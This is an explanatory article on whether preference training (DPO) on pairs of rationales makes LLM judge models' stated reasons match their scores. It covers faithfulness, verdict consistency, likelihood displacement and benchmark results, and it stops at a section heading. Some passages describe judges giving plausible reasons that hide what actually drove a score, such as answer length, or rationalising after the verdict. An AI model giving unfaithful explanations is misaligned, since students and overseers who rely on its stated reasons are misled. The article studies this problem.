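# Does Preference Training on Pairs of Rationales Make a Model's Stated Reasons Match Its Scores?

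## What it means for a stated reason to match a score

A judge model is a language model used to score or compare texts. Researchers have tried such models on school science answers, essays and mathematics exams, and AI developers use them to decide which of two chatbot responses is better. The score or choice the model gives is its verdict. Many also write a rationale, an explanation of the verdict in ordinary language.

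In exam marking, an explanation is close to a requirement. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) sets several conditions for a useful grading assistant, including that each score be traceable to explicit criteria in the rubric (the marking scheme), and leaves the final decision to the instructor. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) similarly requires an accurate score to also provide defensible evidence about the quality of the answer. Rationales can also help diagnose inconsistent scoring. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) looked for its causes in the reasons that both kinds of rater gave for their essay scores.

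Developers can train a model on explanations as well as scores. The training data often consists of pairs of rationales for the same input, one marked preferred (chosen) and the other dispreferred (rejected). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate only the chosen rationales. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both, raising the probability of the chosen rationale relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model. This training might make the model's reasons match its scores on answers outside its training data, or it might mainly teach the model to distinguish the chosen from the rejected rationales in its training pairs. An experiment can tell these outcomes apart only if "match" is defined first, because the word can refer to at least five different properties.

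### Reasons before the score and reasons after it

Take a science question about an experiment in which a class leaves samples of stone in vinegar. The question asks for two details that anyone repeating the experiment would need. The rubric accepts the amount of vinegar and the size of the containers, at one mark each. A student writes: "You need to know how much vinegar to pour into each container." The answer contains one of the two elements and earns 1. (The example is fictional, but it resembles a real question on which Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating LLMs with Preference Optimization on Thought Trees for Generating Rationale*, trained a marking model.)

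A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything already written. If the rationale comes first, a sentence such as "it gives no size for the containers" becomes part of the input from which the model computes the score. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, whose judge model writes its rationale before its choice, express this as a sum over possible rationales. With *p* for the prompt, *r* for the rationale and *y* for the verdict:

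P(y | p) = Σ_r P(y | r, p) · P(r | p)

If the rationale comes first, changing which rationales the model tends to write can change the score. If the score comes first, the model draws *y* from P(y | p) and then draws *r* from P(r | y, p), so the rationale cannot affect the score. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies this second arrangement, in which models answer a multiple-choice question and then explain their answer.

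The restriction applies only within a single output. Training on explanations written after the verdict can still change later verdicts, because the same weights usually produce both. Admoni and colleagues therefore also tested a setup in which the untrained model answers and the trained model only explains.

A rationale written before the score can affect it, but doesn't necessarily do so. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, point out that step-by-step reasoning can look plausible while having only a weak connection to the model's internal computations. In post-hoc rationalisation, for example, the model settles on an answer and then generates a justification for it, even if the justification appears first in the text. Ye and colleagues deliberately produce something similar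 for part of their training data. They tell the model which of two responses is better and have it write a rationale and a matching verdict, so the verdict is already in the prompt when the model writes the rationale.

The order of score and reasons can also be hard to classify. Li and colleagues have the model put the score inside the rationale, and a second model extracts it. In the examples they print, the first sentence gives the score ("The student's answer scored 0 points"), and most of the reasons come after it, too late to influence it.

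### Five properties, one student answer

Suppose that a judge model could produce any of four outputs for the vinegar answer.

| | Rationale | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The answer names the amount of vinegar. It gives no size for the containers. | 1 |
| B | The answer names the amount of vinegar, and "each container" covers the containers. | 2 |
| C | The answer names the amount of vinegar. It gives no size for the containers. | 2 |
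| D | The answer names the amount of vinegar. It gives no size for the containers. | 1 |

The first property is a correct verdict, meaning the score equals the mark the rubric assigns. A and D have this property, but B and C do not. Li and colleagues write a rubric as a function of a list of yes/no decisions, one for each required element. For the vinegar answer, the true list is (yes, no) and the function counts the yeses, so the mark is 1. The counting is mechanical, so the difficult step is deciding which elements are present.

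Verdict consistency can be defined in the same notation. Each rationale implies its own yes/no list, and the rationale is consistent with the verdict if applying the rubric to that list yields the score the model gave. B's list is (yes, yes), which scores 2, so B is consistent but wrong. C's list is (yes, no), which scores 1, but the model gave 2, so C is inconsistent. Cases like C occur in practice. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judge models marking human mathematics solutions, contains two worked cases in which the judge names the student's key error but still scores the solution too high. Its interpretation is that the judge detects errors well enough but applies a more permissive scoring policy than the expert.

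To check verdict consistency, a person or program must infer a verdict from the rationale alone. In *PRIMEAPE*, a multilingual benchmark for judge models, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) do this with a natural-language-inference model, which estimates whether one text implies another. They then compare the inferred verdict with the judge's own verdict and, separately, with the human one. Both comparisons are needed because a judge can defend a mistaken verdict coherently, as in output B.

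A judge can also give the right score for the wrong reasons. If it credited the student with the size of the containers and overlooked the vinegar, its list would be (no, yes) and its score 1, which is correct and consistent. But its rationale would lack the third property, agreement with human reasons. An expert marker would give two reasons for the score, that the answer includes the amount of vinegar and that it omits the container size. Rationales A, C and D contain both, B contains one, and the rationale with the elements swapped contains neither.

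Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured this for judges that compare two responses. They broke expert explanations into separate reasons and had a language model match these to the judge's reasons, counting each of the judge's reasons at most once. The score is the share of the experts' reasons that the judge also gives, averaged over examples. In one example, a user asks for advertisements for a product called "Tips", with a limit of 100. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both choose the response that the experts preferred. The experts gave four reasons, including that the losing response never names the product and exceeds the limit. o3 gives three of these reasons, while o3-mini gives none. In favor of its choice, o3-mini cites the emoji, the clear labels and the winning response's heading, "Under 100 Characters", but it doesn't check the length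 of either response.

Wang and colleagues call right choices made for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a stronger term than the measurement can support. If emoji and headings decided o3-mini's choice, its rationale was an honest account of a poor way of judging. The measure is also a form of recall, the share of the human reasons that the judge found. Adding spurious reasons therefore carries little penalty, except in evaluation, where the list has a fixed length.

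The fourth property is faithfulness, which means that a rationale reflects what produced the verdict. D lacks it, though a reader couldn't tell this from D's text. Suppose that A and D come from two different judge models. When a tester replaces "how much vinegar" with irrelevant words, the first model's score falls to 0 and the second's stays at 1. When the tester keeps the student's sentence and adds filler, the first model still gives 1 but the second gives 2, because it is scoring length. This fault is realistic, since older automated scoring systems openly used answer length as a feature, and Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of twelve judge models favoured the longer response more often than human annotators did.

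Plausibility, the fifth property, is how convincing a rationale is to a reader, whatever produced the verdict. A and D are equally plausible because they are the same text. B might convince a reader in a hurry. C is convincing until the reader looks at the score. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility from faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They give the example of a text generator that learns from written explanations to justify a model's decisions. Its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. They add that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. A student appealing against D would be in roughly that position, because they would be arguing about vinegar when the score came from the word count.

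Agarwal and colleagues, in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), argue that language models already lean towards plausible explanations and suggest that training on human preferences may contribute to this. They also note that researchers have no agreed measure of faithfulness, and a 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports the same. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. The tester's deletions and padding are one such proxy. They show that length affects the second model's scores, but they would miss any influence the tester had not thought to vary.

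### Pairs of rationales, and response pairs with a rationale attached

Ordinary preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request, with a label recording which one people prefer. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds to each pair one machine-written rationale that explains the preference. Its training objective keeps the usual DPO term and adds a weighted term that raises the probability of the rationale. Because there is no rejected rationale, the model learns to imitate the explanation but not to prefer it over a worse one. The main results, such as needing up to three times less data than plain DPO, concern the quality of the responses. They leave open whether training on pairs of good and bad rationales improves a judge's reasons.

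The two designs are easy to confuse because a judge's input can itself be a pair of responses. Ye and colleagues start from a question with two candidate responses, but they apply DPO to pairs of judgments about those responses. Each judgment has its own rationale and verdict, so this is training on rationale pairs.

### The same words for different properties

Researchers use "self-consistency" and "rationale consistency" for several of the properties above, and the meaning of "faithful" varies nearly as much. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a definition of faithfulness errors that covers departures from the user's input and contradictions within the generated text, neither of which concerns what produced the answer.

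| Work | Term in the work | What it refers to | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhailov and colleagues | self-consistency | the verdict implied by the rationale, compared with the judge's own | verdict consistency |
| Wang and colleagues | rationale consistency | the share of human reasons that the judge also gives | agreement with human reasons |
| Admoni and colleagues | self-consistency | how similarly the input words weigh in producing the answer and the explanation | attribution agreement |
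| *RealMath-Eval* | judge self-consistency | scoring errors on solutions written by language models | correct verdict |
| Li and colleagues | marking rubric faithfulness | whether the rationale applies the rubric properly | correct use of the rubric |

Attribution agreement is a proxy for faithfulness. It compares estimates of how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation. Low agreement suggests that the explanation draws on different evidence from the answer, but high agreement is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, since a model could rely on the word "vinegar" in both and use it differently in each.

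### What ranked the pair, and did both sides carry the same verdict?

What a model can learn from a set of rationale pairs depends on these two questions, as the vinegar answer shows. If we rank A over B because A has the correct mark, A also has the better reasons, so the model can fit the preference by learning about either the reasons or the score. If we rank A over C on the same basis, their reasons are identical, so the model can learn only from the score.

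Rationales B and C both give a score of 2. Ranking by verdict consistency would favour B, which mentions an imaginary container size, while ranking by agreement with human reasons would favour C. Even an expert could not make a useful pair of A and D by reading them, because telling them apart requires testing the model that wrote them.

The main experiments differ on both questions. Li and colleagues prefer rationales whose mark equals the examiner's and reject those whose mark does not, so the two sides always carry different verdicts. Ye and colleagues use the human label, choosing judgments in favor of the response that people preferred and rejecting those that favor the other or make no clear choice. Admoni and colleagues hold the answer fixed, sample five explanations of it, and pair the one with the highest attribution agreement with the one with the lowest. Sun and colleagues sample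 several chains of reasoning for a question and pair the most and least faithful according to one chosen measure. Their selection formula places no condition on the answer, so it does not by itself prevent the two sides from reaching different verdicts.

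## Why a model can fit the training pairs without explaining better

The DPO loss depends only on how probable two fixed texts are. It does not measure what the model would write on its own or whether the reasons in either text support the score. A falling loss shows that the model separates the chosen rationales from the rejected ones, but it could be using any difference between them.

### The loss and its margin

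Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. Write *p* for the prompt, *t⁺* for the chosen text and *t⁻* for the rejected text, where each text consists of a rationale and a verdict. For one pair, the loss is

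L = −log σ(m)

m = β · [ log( π(t⁺ | p) / π_ref(t⁺ | p) ) − log( π(t⁻ | p) / π_ref(t⁻ | p) ) ]

Here π(t | p) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so their natural logarithms are easier to work with. A rationale of 40 tokens might have a log-probability of −80. π_ref is the same quantity under the reference model, a frozen copy that usually comes from SFT. Each log ratio is therefore the change in a text's log-probability since DPO began. The constant β scales these changes, and the margin m is the difference between the two scaled changes. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1.

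Before the first update, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

Each update also shrinks as the margin m grows. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) derives an update size proportional to βσ(−m), where σ(−m) falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.047 at a margin of 3. Once any difference between the two texts has produced a large margin, the pair hardly changes the model, even if the model has not yet learned the difference that the ranking was based on.

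Two examples with β = 0.1 show how little a good margin guarantees.

| | Chosen text, log-probability | Rejected text, log-probability | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | −80 → −90 | −85 → −125 | 3.0 | 0.693 → 0.049 |
| Example 2 | −100 → −98 | −90 → −95 | 0.7 | 0.693 → 0.403 |

In example 1, the log-probability of the chosen rationale falls by 10 and that of the rejected rationale falls by 40, so the margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 40) = 3.0 and the loss is close to zero. But the model is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely to write the chosen rationale than it was before training.

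In example 2, training makes the chosen text more probable and the rejected text less probable, and the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7. But the reference model gave the rejected text a much higher probability to begin with, and the trained model still gives it about 20 times the probability of the chosen one (e³). Even so, the pair counts as a success in the pair accuracy.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

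*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows how far the loss must fall before a pair like example 2 changes order. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected text than for the chosen text by *c*, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss has fallen to −log σ(βc). In example 2, *c* is 10, so the loss would have to fall to 0.313, a margin of 1.

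They then trained three models with DPO on a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the run they describe most fully, which used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs had changed order by the time the validation loss was lowest. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

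Length accounts for part of this. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, and people tend to prefer longer responses. On one validation set, four publicly released models ranked 40 to 42% of pairs correctly by total probability, but 53 to 54% by probability per token. Chen and colleagues don't recommend either figure as a measure of a model's quality.

Their results on the model's own responses are more relevant to rationales. At several points in training, they had GPT-4 compare 500 of these responses with a baseline. Early on, the responses and the ranking of the pairs both improved. Later the responses got worse while the ranking and the loss on test pairs kept improving, so a developer who tracked only the pairs would have missed the decline.

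### Where the lost probability goes

Example 1 shows what *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the chosen texts become less probable on average than before training. If "it gives no size for the containers" loses probability to "it leaves out how big the containers are", the marker's explanation is as good as before, because the two mean the same thing. The explanation can get worse when the probability moves to texts with a different meaning.

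Razin and colleagues produced this problem in a very simple setting, a single prompt with one-token responses. When they trained one small model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and the rejected response were refusals. The refusal rate of the larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts and fell similarly on held-out ones.

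Their explanation is that the two texts in a pair can be too similar. As a model processes a text, it represents each position by a vector. Let H⁺ be the sum of these vectors for the chosen text and H⁻ the sum for the rejected text. Their similarity score is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction, and an update that lowers the probability of the rejected text then tends to lower that of the chosen text too. When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the probability of the chosen texts fell more in the groups with higher scores. Plain overlap in wording did not predict these falls. In the refusal data, pairs of two refusals scored higher than pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer. Two explanations of the same score may well resemble two refusals in this respect, though the experiments did not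 include rationale pairs.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found a further cause in the softmax, which turns a model's raw scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and that an update pushes down only the third. One gradient step of size 1 on the raw scores changes the probabilities to about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token loses about half its probability, although the update did not target it, and the most likely token gains. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected text was already improbable. In DPO, the upward push on the chosen text works against this effect, and the result depends on how the two updates interact in the model's shared weights.

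Improbable texts are common when the pairs come from another model, or from an earlier version of the one in training. Old pairs also correct mistakes the model may no longer make, and contain none of its new ones. New samples from the current model can help with both problems. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, measured how often a judge preferred their model's responses to GPT-4's. The rate rose from 5.9% to 10.1% after DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Two further rounds on newly sampled responses raised it to 13.9% when a separate reward model ranked the samples, but only to 11.1% when the DPO-trained model's own log ratios ranked them.

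These results date from 2024, and later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that chosen and rejected texts lost probability together in a 410-million-parameter model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds squeezing in models that process images as well as text, and links it to rejected answers that are too easy to tell apart from the chosen ones. *ACPO* (2026) also studies such models, and reports several training methods that reached nearly the same final margin, about 27, but had very different effects on the probability of the chosen answers. Under standard DPO, the chosen answers gained probability, then lost most of that gain and ended slightly above where they started. This is a milder case than Razin and colleagues' definition describes.

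*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes a different penalty for moving away from the reference model, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes an optimiser that avoids sharply curved regions of the loss. Both repairs are more complex than the usual one.

### Adding an imitation loss

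Many developers add an SFT term on the chosen text to the DPO loss:

L_total = L_DPO − λ · (1/|t⁺|) · log π(t⁺ | p)

Here |t⁺| is the number of tokens in the chosen text, and λ sets the weight of the new term. In example 1, with a chosen text of 40 tokens and λ = 0.5, the imitation term starts at 0.5 × 80/40 = 1.0 and rises to 1.125 as the chosen text becomes less likely, which gives a total loss of 1.17. If the chosen text had stayed at −80 and the rejected text had fallen to −115, the margin would also be 3.0, but the total would be 1.05. DPO alone gives these two outcomes the same loss, but with the added term, the loss is lower for the one that keeps the chosen text probable. The term doesn't rule out displacement, though, since 1.17 is still well below the starting total of 1.69.

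In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues obtained a larger improvement by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. The evidence on reasoning tasks is weaker. Displacement could plausibly do more damage there because only a few responses are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics problems, using a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The model solved 49.8% of the problems after training with DPO, 53.6% with DPOP, which penalises a fall in the probability of the chosen text, and 53.9% with ORPO, which builds the imitation loss into its objective. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but with only five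 runs per method, a real gain of a few points is still quite possible.

Even when the remedy works, it only keeps the model likely to write the chosen rationale for a training input. It adds no information about why that rationale was better.

### How much of the margin comes from the verdict?

The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so it splits into a part for the rationale *r* and a part for the verdict *y*. If the rationale comes first,

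log π(r, y | p) = log π(r | p) + log π(y | r, p)

The margin splits in the same way, and either part can make it large.

Suppose the training data contains a pair of rationales for the vinegar answer, which deserves 1 mark. Both open with the score, as in Li and colleagues' examples. The chosen text begins "The answer scored 1 point" and the rejected one "The answer scored 2 points". Before training, the model gives the "1" a probability of 0.4 and the "2" a probability of 0.5. After training, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.001. The log-probability of the chosen score has risen by 0.69 and that of the rejected score has fallen by 6.21, so together they add 0.1 × 6.9 = 0.69 to the margin. This alone lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.41, even if the model's probabilities for every word of the reasons stay the same.

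The model may have learned to mark this answer correctly, which is useful. It may also have learned to give lower marks in general, if most of the rejected scores in the data were too high. Phrases that indicate the score, such as "both elements are present", can let the model fit the pairs without explaining better, just as the digit itself can.

When the score comes at the end, training on the pair can even reduce verdict consistency. The rejected text might be output B from the vinegar example, which wrongly credits both elements and gives 2. The model can lower the loss by making B's reasons less likely or by making a score of 2 less likely after those reasons. In the second case, it learns to credit both elements but award only one mark.

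The verdict may not dominate in practice. It takes up one or two tokens, while a rationale may have a hundred, so many small changes across the rationale could add up to more than the change in the verdict. Anyone with access to the model could check this for a given dataset by summing the log ratios separately over the verdict, the phrases that announce it and the remaining words.

Using pairs with the same verdict on both sides mostly prevents this. If the score comes first, its contribution is the same for both texts and cancels exactly. If the score comes last, a small difference can remain, because the model computes the score's probability from two different rationales. The drawback is that the two texts become more alike, and Razin and colleagues found the most displacement in similar pairs.

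### Length and format

Even when both rationales in a pair reach the same verdict, they still differ in ways unrelated to the quality of their reasons. A long rejected rationale has more tokens whose probability can fall, so the model's margin between the two can grow because of length. The margin can also grow because of headings, numbered points or a stock opening phrase, if these are more common among the chosen or the rejected rationales.

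Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, followed a 4-billion-parameter model as it learned easily separated pairs about company filings. In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the chosen text was a detailed answer of around 200 words, and the rejected text was a version that another model had cut to about half the length and stripped of numbers, dates and section references. In the other pairs, the chosen text was a correct software command, and the rejected text was a command with the wrong tool name. Yuan divided log-probabilities by text length because the model could otherwise have fit the first kind of pair on length alone. Yuan also added the imitation loss with λ = 0.5.

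The margin grew to about 7 by the training software's measure, and to about 3 when Yuan measured it on the model's uncompressed weights. More than 96% of the margin came from the rejected texts becoming less likely. The likelihood of the chosen texts stayed close to its starting value, so the imitation loss seems to have worked as intended.

Yuan then tested three tasks with 160 items each, over eight training runs. Performance at writing software commands, the only task the pairs had covered, fell slightly, by 3.5 percentage points. Accuracy at extracting a company, section and date from a passage barely changed (−0.55 points), while accuracy at sorting questions into five categories fell by 30 points. The sorting task requires only a label, the output least like the long prose of the chosen answers, and Yuan suggests that this mismatch may explain the drop. Three tasks are too few to confirm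 this, and because no run omitted the imitation loss, it is unclear which part of the training was responsible. A judge's score is also just a label, so it makes sense to check a judge's scores as well as its prose after training it on long rationales.

### A small set of rationale pairs

Most of the experiments so far used pairs of ordinary responses. In *POVQA*, Dahal, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to pairs of responses that each contain a rationale and an answer. Their model uses subtitles and compressed video to answer questions about films, and writes its reasoning before its final answer. The dataset has only 239 questions from 12 films, with a human answer and rationale for each question. The researchers tested the model on questions from films they had kept out of training.

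They first trained the model by SFT on the human rationales and answers, then by DPO. Before either step, the best score for word overlap with the human answers was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1. SFT raised it to 0.550, and the best result after DPO was 0.543. To isolate the effect of DPO, they compared the best SFT and DPO results for each of four ways of compressing the video. Overlap with the human answers fell in all four, by 0.002 to 0.009. Two measures of similarity between the model's rationales and the human ones changed by −0.009 to +0.007, and five of the eight changes were positive.

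Differences this small mean little when each result comes from a single training run. Dahal and colleagues don't state how many preference pairs they used or how they produced the rejected side, so we can't judge what the model could have learned from the pairs. Their format keeps the reasoning and the answer in separate fields, so they could easily have divided the margin between the two, but they report no such division. They also didn't test whether the reasoning supported the answer.

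A test on a different dataset gave a clearer result. On 5,000 multiple-choice questions about television episodes, the model's accuracy fell from 69.7% before SFT and DPO to 64.7% after both. The sampling error is about 1.4 points, so the fall is probably real. Dahal and colleagues give no figure for SFT alone, so either stage could have caused it.

### A ladder of held-out tests

"Held-out" can refer to very different tests. For a model trained on rationales for the vinegar question, they form a rough ladder.

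| Held out | Example | What a good result makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs | Other rationales for the same students' answers | The model has memorised particular rationales |
| New inputs | Other students' answers to the vinegar question | It has memorised particular answers |
| New questions | A question with its own rubric | It has learned stock reasons, such as "gives no size for the containers" |
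| New datasets | Another subject, with other examiners | It has learned the habits of one dataset |
| New measures | Verdict consistency, after training on pairs ranked by the correct mark | It has learned only the property that ranked the pairs |

The original DPO paper did not establish how well DPO generalises beyond its training distribution compared with a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues tested this on pairs of ordinary responses. They trained three models on each of three datasets, once with DPO and once as reward models, and measured how often each picked the preferred response. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, DPO averaged 76.7% and the reward models 76.6%. On five other datasets, the averages fell to 63.5% and 66.3%, where guessing would give 50%. DPO fell about three points further, but most of the fall was common to both methods, so it reflects the difficulty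 of moving between datasets more than a flaw in DPO.

They also varied one thing at a time, using a single small model. In one test, they trained it on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. In another, they kept the same kind of prompt but took the responses from a different model. DPO did worse than the reward model in both tests. The second test resembles the case of a judge model whose rationales have drifted from those in its training pairs.

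At every level of testing, a tester can either ask the model to choose between two rationales or have it write one. Choosing is the easier test to run, but Chen and colleagues found that a model can get better at it while its own writing gets worse. Claims about a model's stated reasons therefore need evidence from rationales the model wrote itself.

With a new measure, a change in format can look like a change in content. Partway through Yuan's training runs, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to fall to 61.6% because the model had begun to write section names differently, such as "1" for "Item 1". When Yuan counted both forms as correct, accuracy was 98.8%. A program that reads scores out of rationales can make the same mistake, so a tester should check some of the apparent failures before concluding that the reasons don't match the scores.

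## How well judge models' explanations match their verdicts without this training

Even without training on pairs of rationales, judge models usually write reasons that agree with their verdicts. They do this more reliably when the verdict is a choice between two responses than when it is a score. Some evidence, mostly from small models, suggests that their reasons leave out things that influenced the verdict. The room for improvement therefore depends on whether a developer wants reasons that agree with the verdict or reasons that include what influenced it.

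### Inferring a hidden verdict

Mikhailov and colleagues tested verdict consistency in twelve judge models from 2024 and 2025. Their benchmark, PRIMEAPE, contains 2,205 pairs of chatbot responses in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose response A, response B or a tie on five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and wrote a reason for each choice. The judges did the same task, writing each rationale before its verdict. A natural-language-inference (entailment) model then inferred each verdict from the rationale without seeing the verdict itself.

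The table gives the results for four of the judges and for the annotators. Each percentage weights A, B and ties equally, so random guessing would score about 33%.

| Who wrote the rationale | Implied verdict matches the writer's own | Implied verdict matches the annotator's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.9% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 42.3% |
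| Human annotators | 82.7% | 82.7% |

These figures leave out Yoruba, where the entailment model recovered only 56% of the annotators' choices from their own reasons.

The entailment model classified 17% of human rationales as not supporting the annotator's own choice, but much of that 17% is probably the model's error. Two readers per language, in English, Norwegian and Urdu, inferred verdicts from rationales without seeing the responses. They recovered the annotator's choice from 99% of 75 human rationales.

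The readers and the entailment model inferred the same verdict from 72% of 390 judge rationales. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance (about a third here), was 0.58. The readers agreed with each other more often, on 92% of the 135 judge rationales that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.88.

The difference matters most where the judge was wrong. When the readers saw rationales for wrong verdicts, they recovered the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time. In most of the remaining cases they couldn't tell. For the same rationales, the entailment model recovered the judge's verdict 70% of the time and the correct one 14% of the time. It therefore understates consistency and classifies seven times as many rationales as supporting the correct verdict instead of the judge's.

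This leaves little room for preference training to improve the consistency of simple choices, and it makes apparent improvements hard to interpret. If training only taught a judge to write more explicitly ("Response A is better because ..."), its entailment score could rise by several points even if its reasons supported its choices no better than before. Some of the 16-point gap between Gemini and Claude may have a similar cause. Claude's rationales covered more of the annotators' reasoning than any other judge's, and an entailment model may find it harder to classify a rationale that discusses the merits of both responses.

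Across the benchmark, verdict consistency was 65.8% even on verdicts that disagreed with the human label, so most wrong verdicts came with a coherent supporting explanation. When Mikhailov and colleagues masked any wording that stated the preference outright, consistency fell only to 59.0%, which suggests that the reasons themselves usually supported the wrong verdict.

"Wrong" here means that the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work another person had reviewed. When the five best judges all gave the same wrong verdict, 57% of the time they had picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. If two responses differ slightly, a judge can easily defend preferring one, so its rationale for a wrong verdict can be coherent without containing a false statement.

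The content of the reasons separated correct from wrong verdicts better. The entailment model estimated that rationales for correct verdicts covered 36–39% of the annotators' reasoning, compared with 21–23% for wrong verdicts. But Mikhailov and colleagues did not check this estimate against human judgments, and the annotators may have left out other valid reasons.

### When the verdict is a mark

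It is harder to infer a judge's mark from its rationale than to infer which answer it chose. A reader may see from the rationale that the student made a serious mistake, but not whether the judge gave 9 points or 10. The mark a reader infers also depends on the marking policy they apply, as two cases from *RealMath-Eval* show.

In this benchmark, experts and judge models marked 224 answers from high-school mathematics exams. One student, simplifying a trigonometric function, replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave 2 points out of 14, because the later work was about the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro identified the same mistake, called it a major error and gave 11 points. According to its rationale, it gave full credit for two results that did not depend on the mistake and partial credit for steps that followed from it.

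A reader using the expert's rubric would infer a low mark from this rationale, so the score looks inconsistent with it. But a reader who accepted the policy stated in the rationale would infer a mark much closer to 11.

The other case is similar. On a question about sequences, the same judge noticed that the student had not proved the general result and had made an error in a sum. It gave 6 points out of 7 for the first part and 4 out of 7 for the second, which add up to its total of 10, but the expert gave 5. Training the judge to be more consistent would not correct either mark, because it needs to learn how many points to deduct for each mistake.

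These are two of four cases that *RealMath-Eval* selected from 64 in which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points. In the other two, the judge accepted an incomplete derivation as valid. In one of them, it noticed that the student had left out some algebra but treated the step as implied. Of the 64 disagreements, 26 were about the severity of an error, 20 about gaps in the logic and 18 about missing or non-standard steps. This classification covers what each disagreement was about but not whether the rationale mentioned the fault, so it doesn't show how often a judge finds an error and then underweights it.

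Ambiguous rubrics are unlikely to explain most of these disagreements. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, 82% of the marks matched the first expert's exactly and none differed by two points or more. The best judge matched the expert on 37.9% of all the answers.

Another way to check whether an explanation matches its verdict is to show both to a second model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, did this with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Two smaller judge models had assessed answers to medical and scientific questions, one rubric criterion at a time. The explanation for a "true" verdict had to support every part of the criterion, while the explanation for a "false" verdict had to identify at least one part that was missing, contradicted or insufficient. A score from 0 to 10 had to be a reasonable summary of the explanation,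 with small differences allowed.

True/false verdicts were consistent with their explanations more often than scores were in seven of the eight settings, which combined two judges, two models that wrote the answers and two subjects. This was so even though the auditor's instructions gave scores some leeway. The result fits the examples from *RealMath-Eval*, where the difficulty was in converting reasons into points. However, the eight settings are not independent, because they involve only two judges. The smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, also became much less consistent when it had to assess all the criteria at once.

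An auditor can judge whether the reasons justify a particular score, which is hard to test with the score hidden. But because it knows the verdict, it may accept an explanation from which nobody would have inferred that verdict. Output D from the vinegar example would also pass both tests, because its reasons fit the rubric and the score, even though the answer's length produced the score.

Judges were also more consistent in seven of the eight settings when they gave the verdict before the explanation. This is probably because a judge can write its explanation to suit a verdict it has already given. A judge can therefore be highly consistent even if its explanations played no part in its verdicts.

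### Judging with and without an explanation

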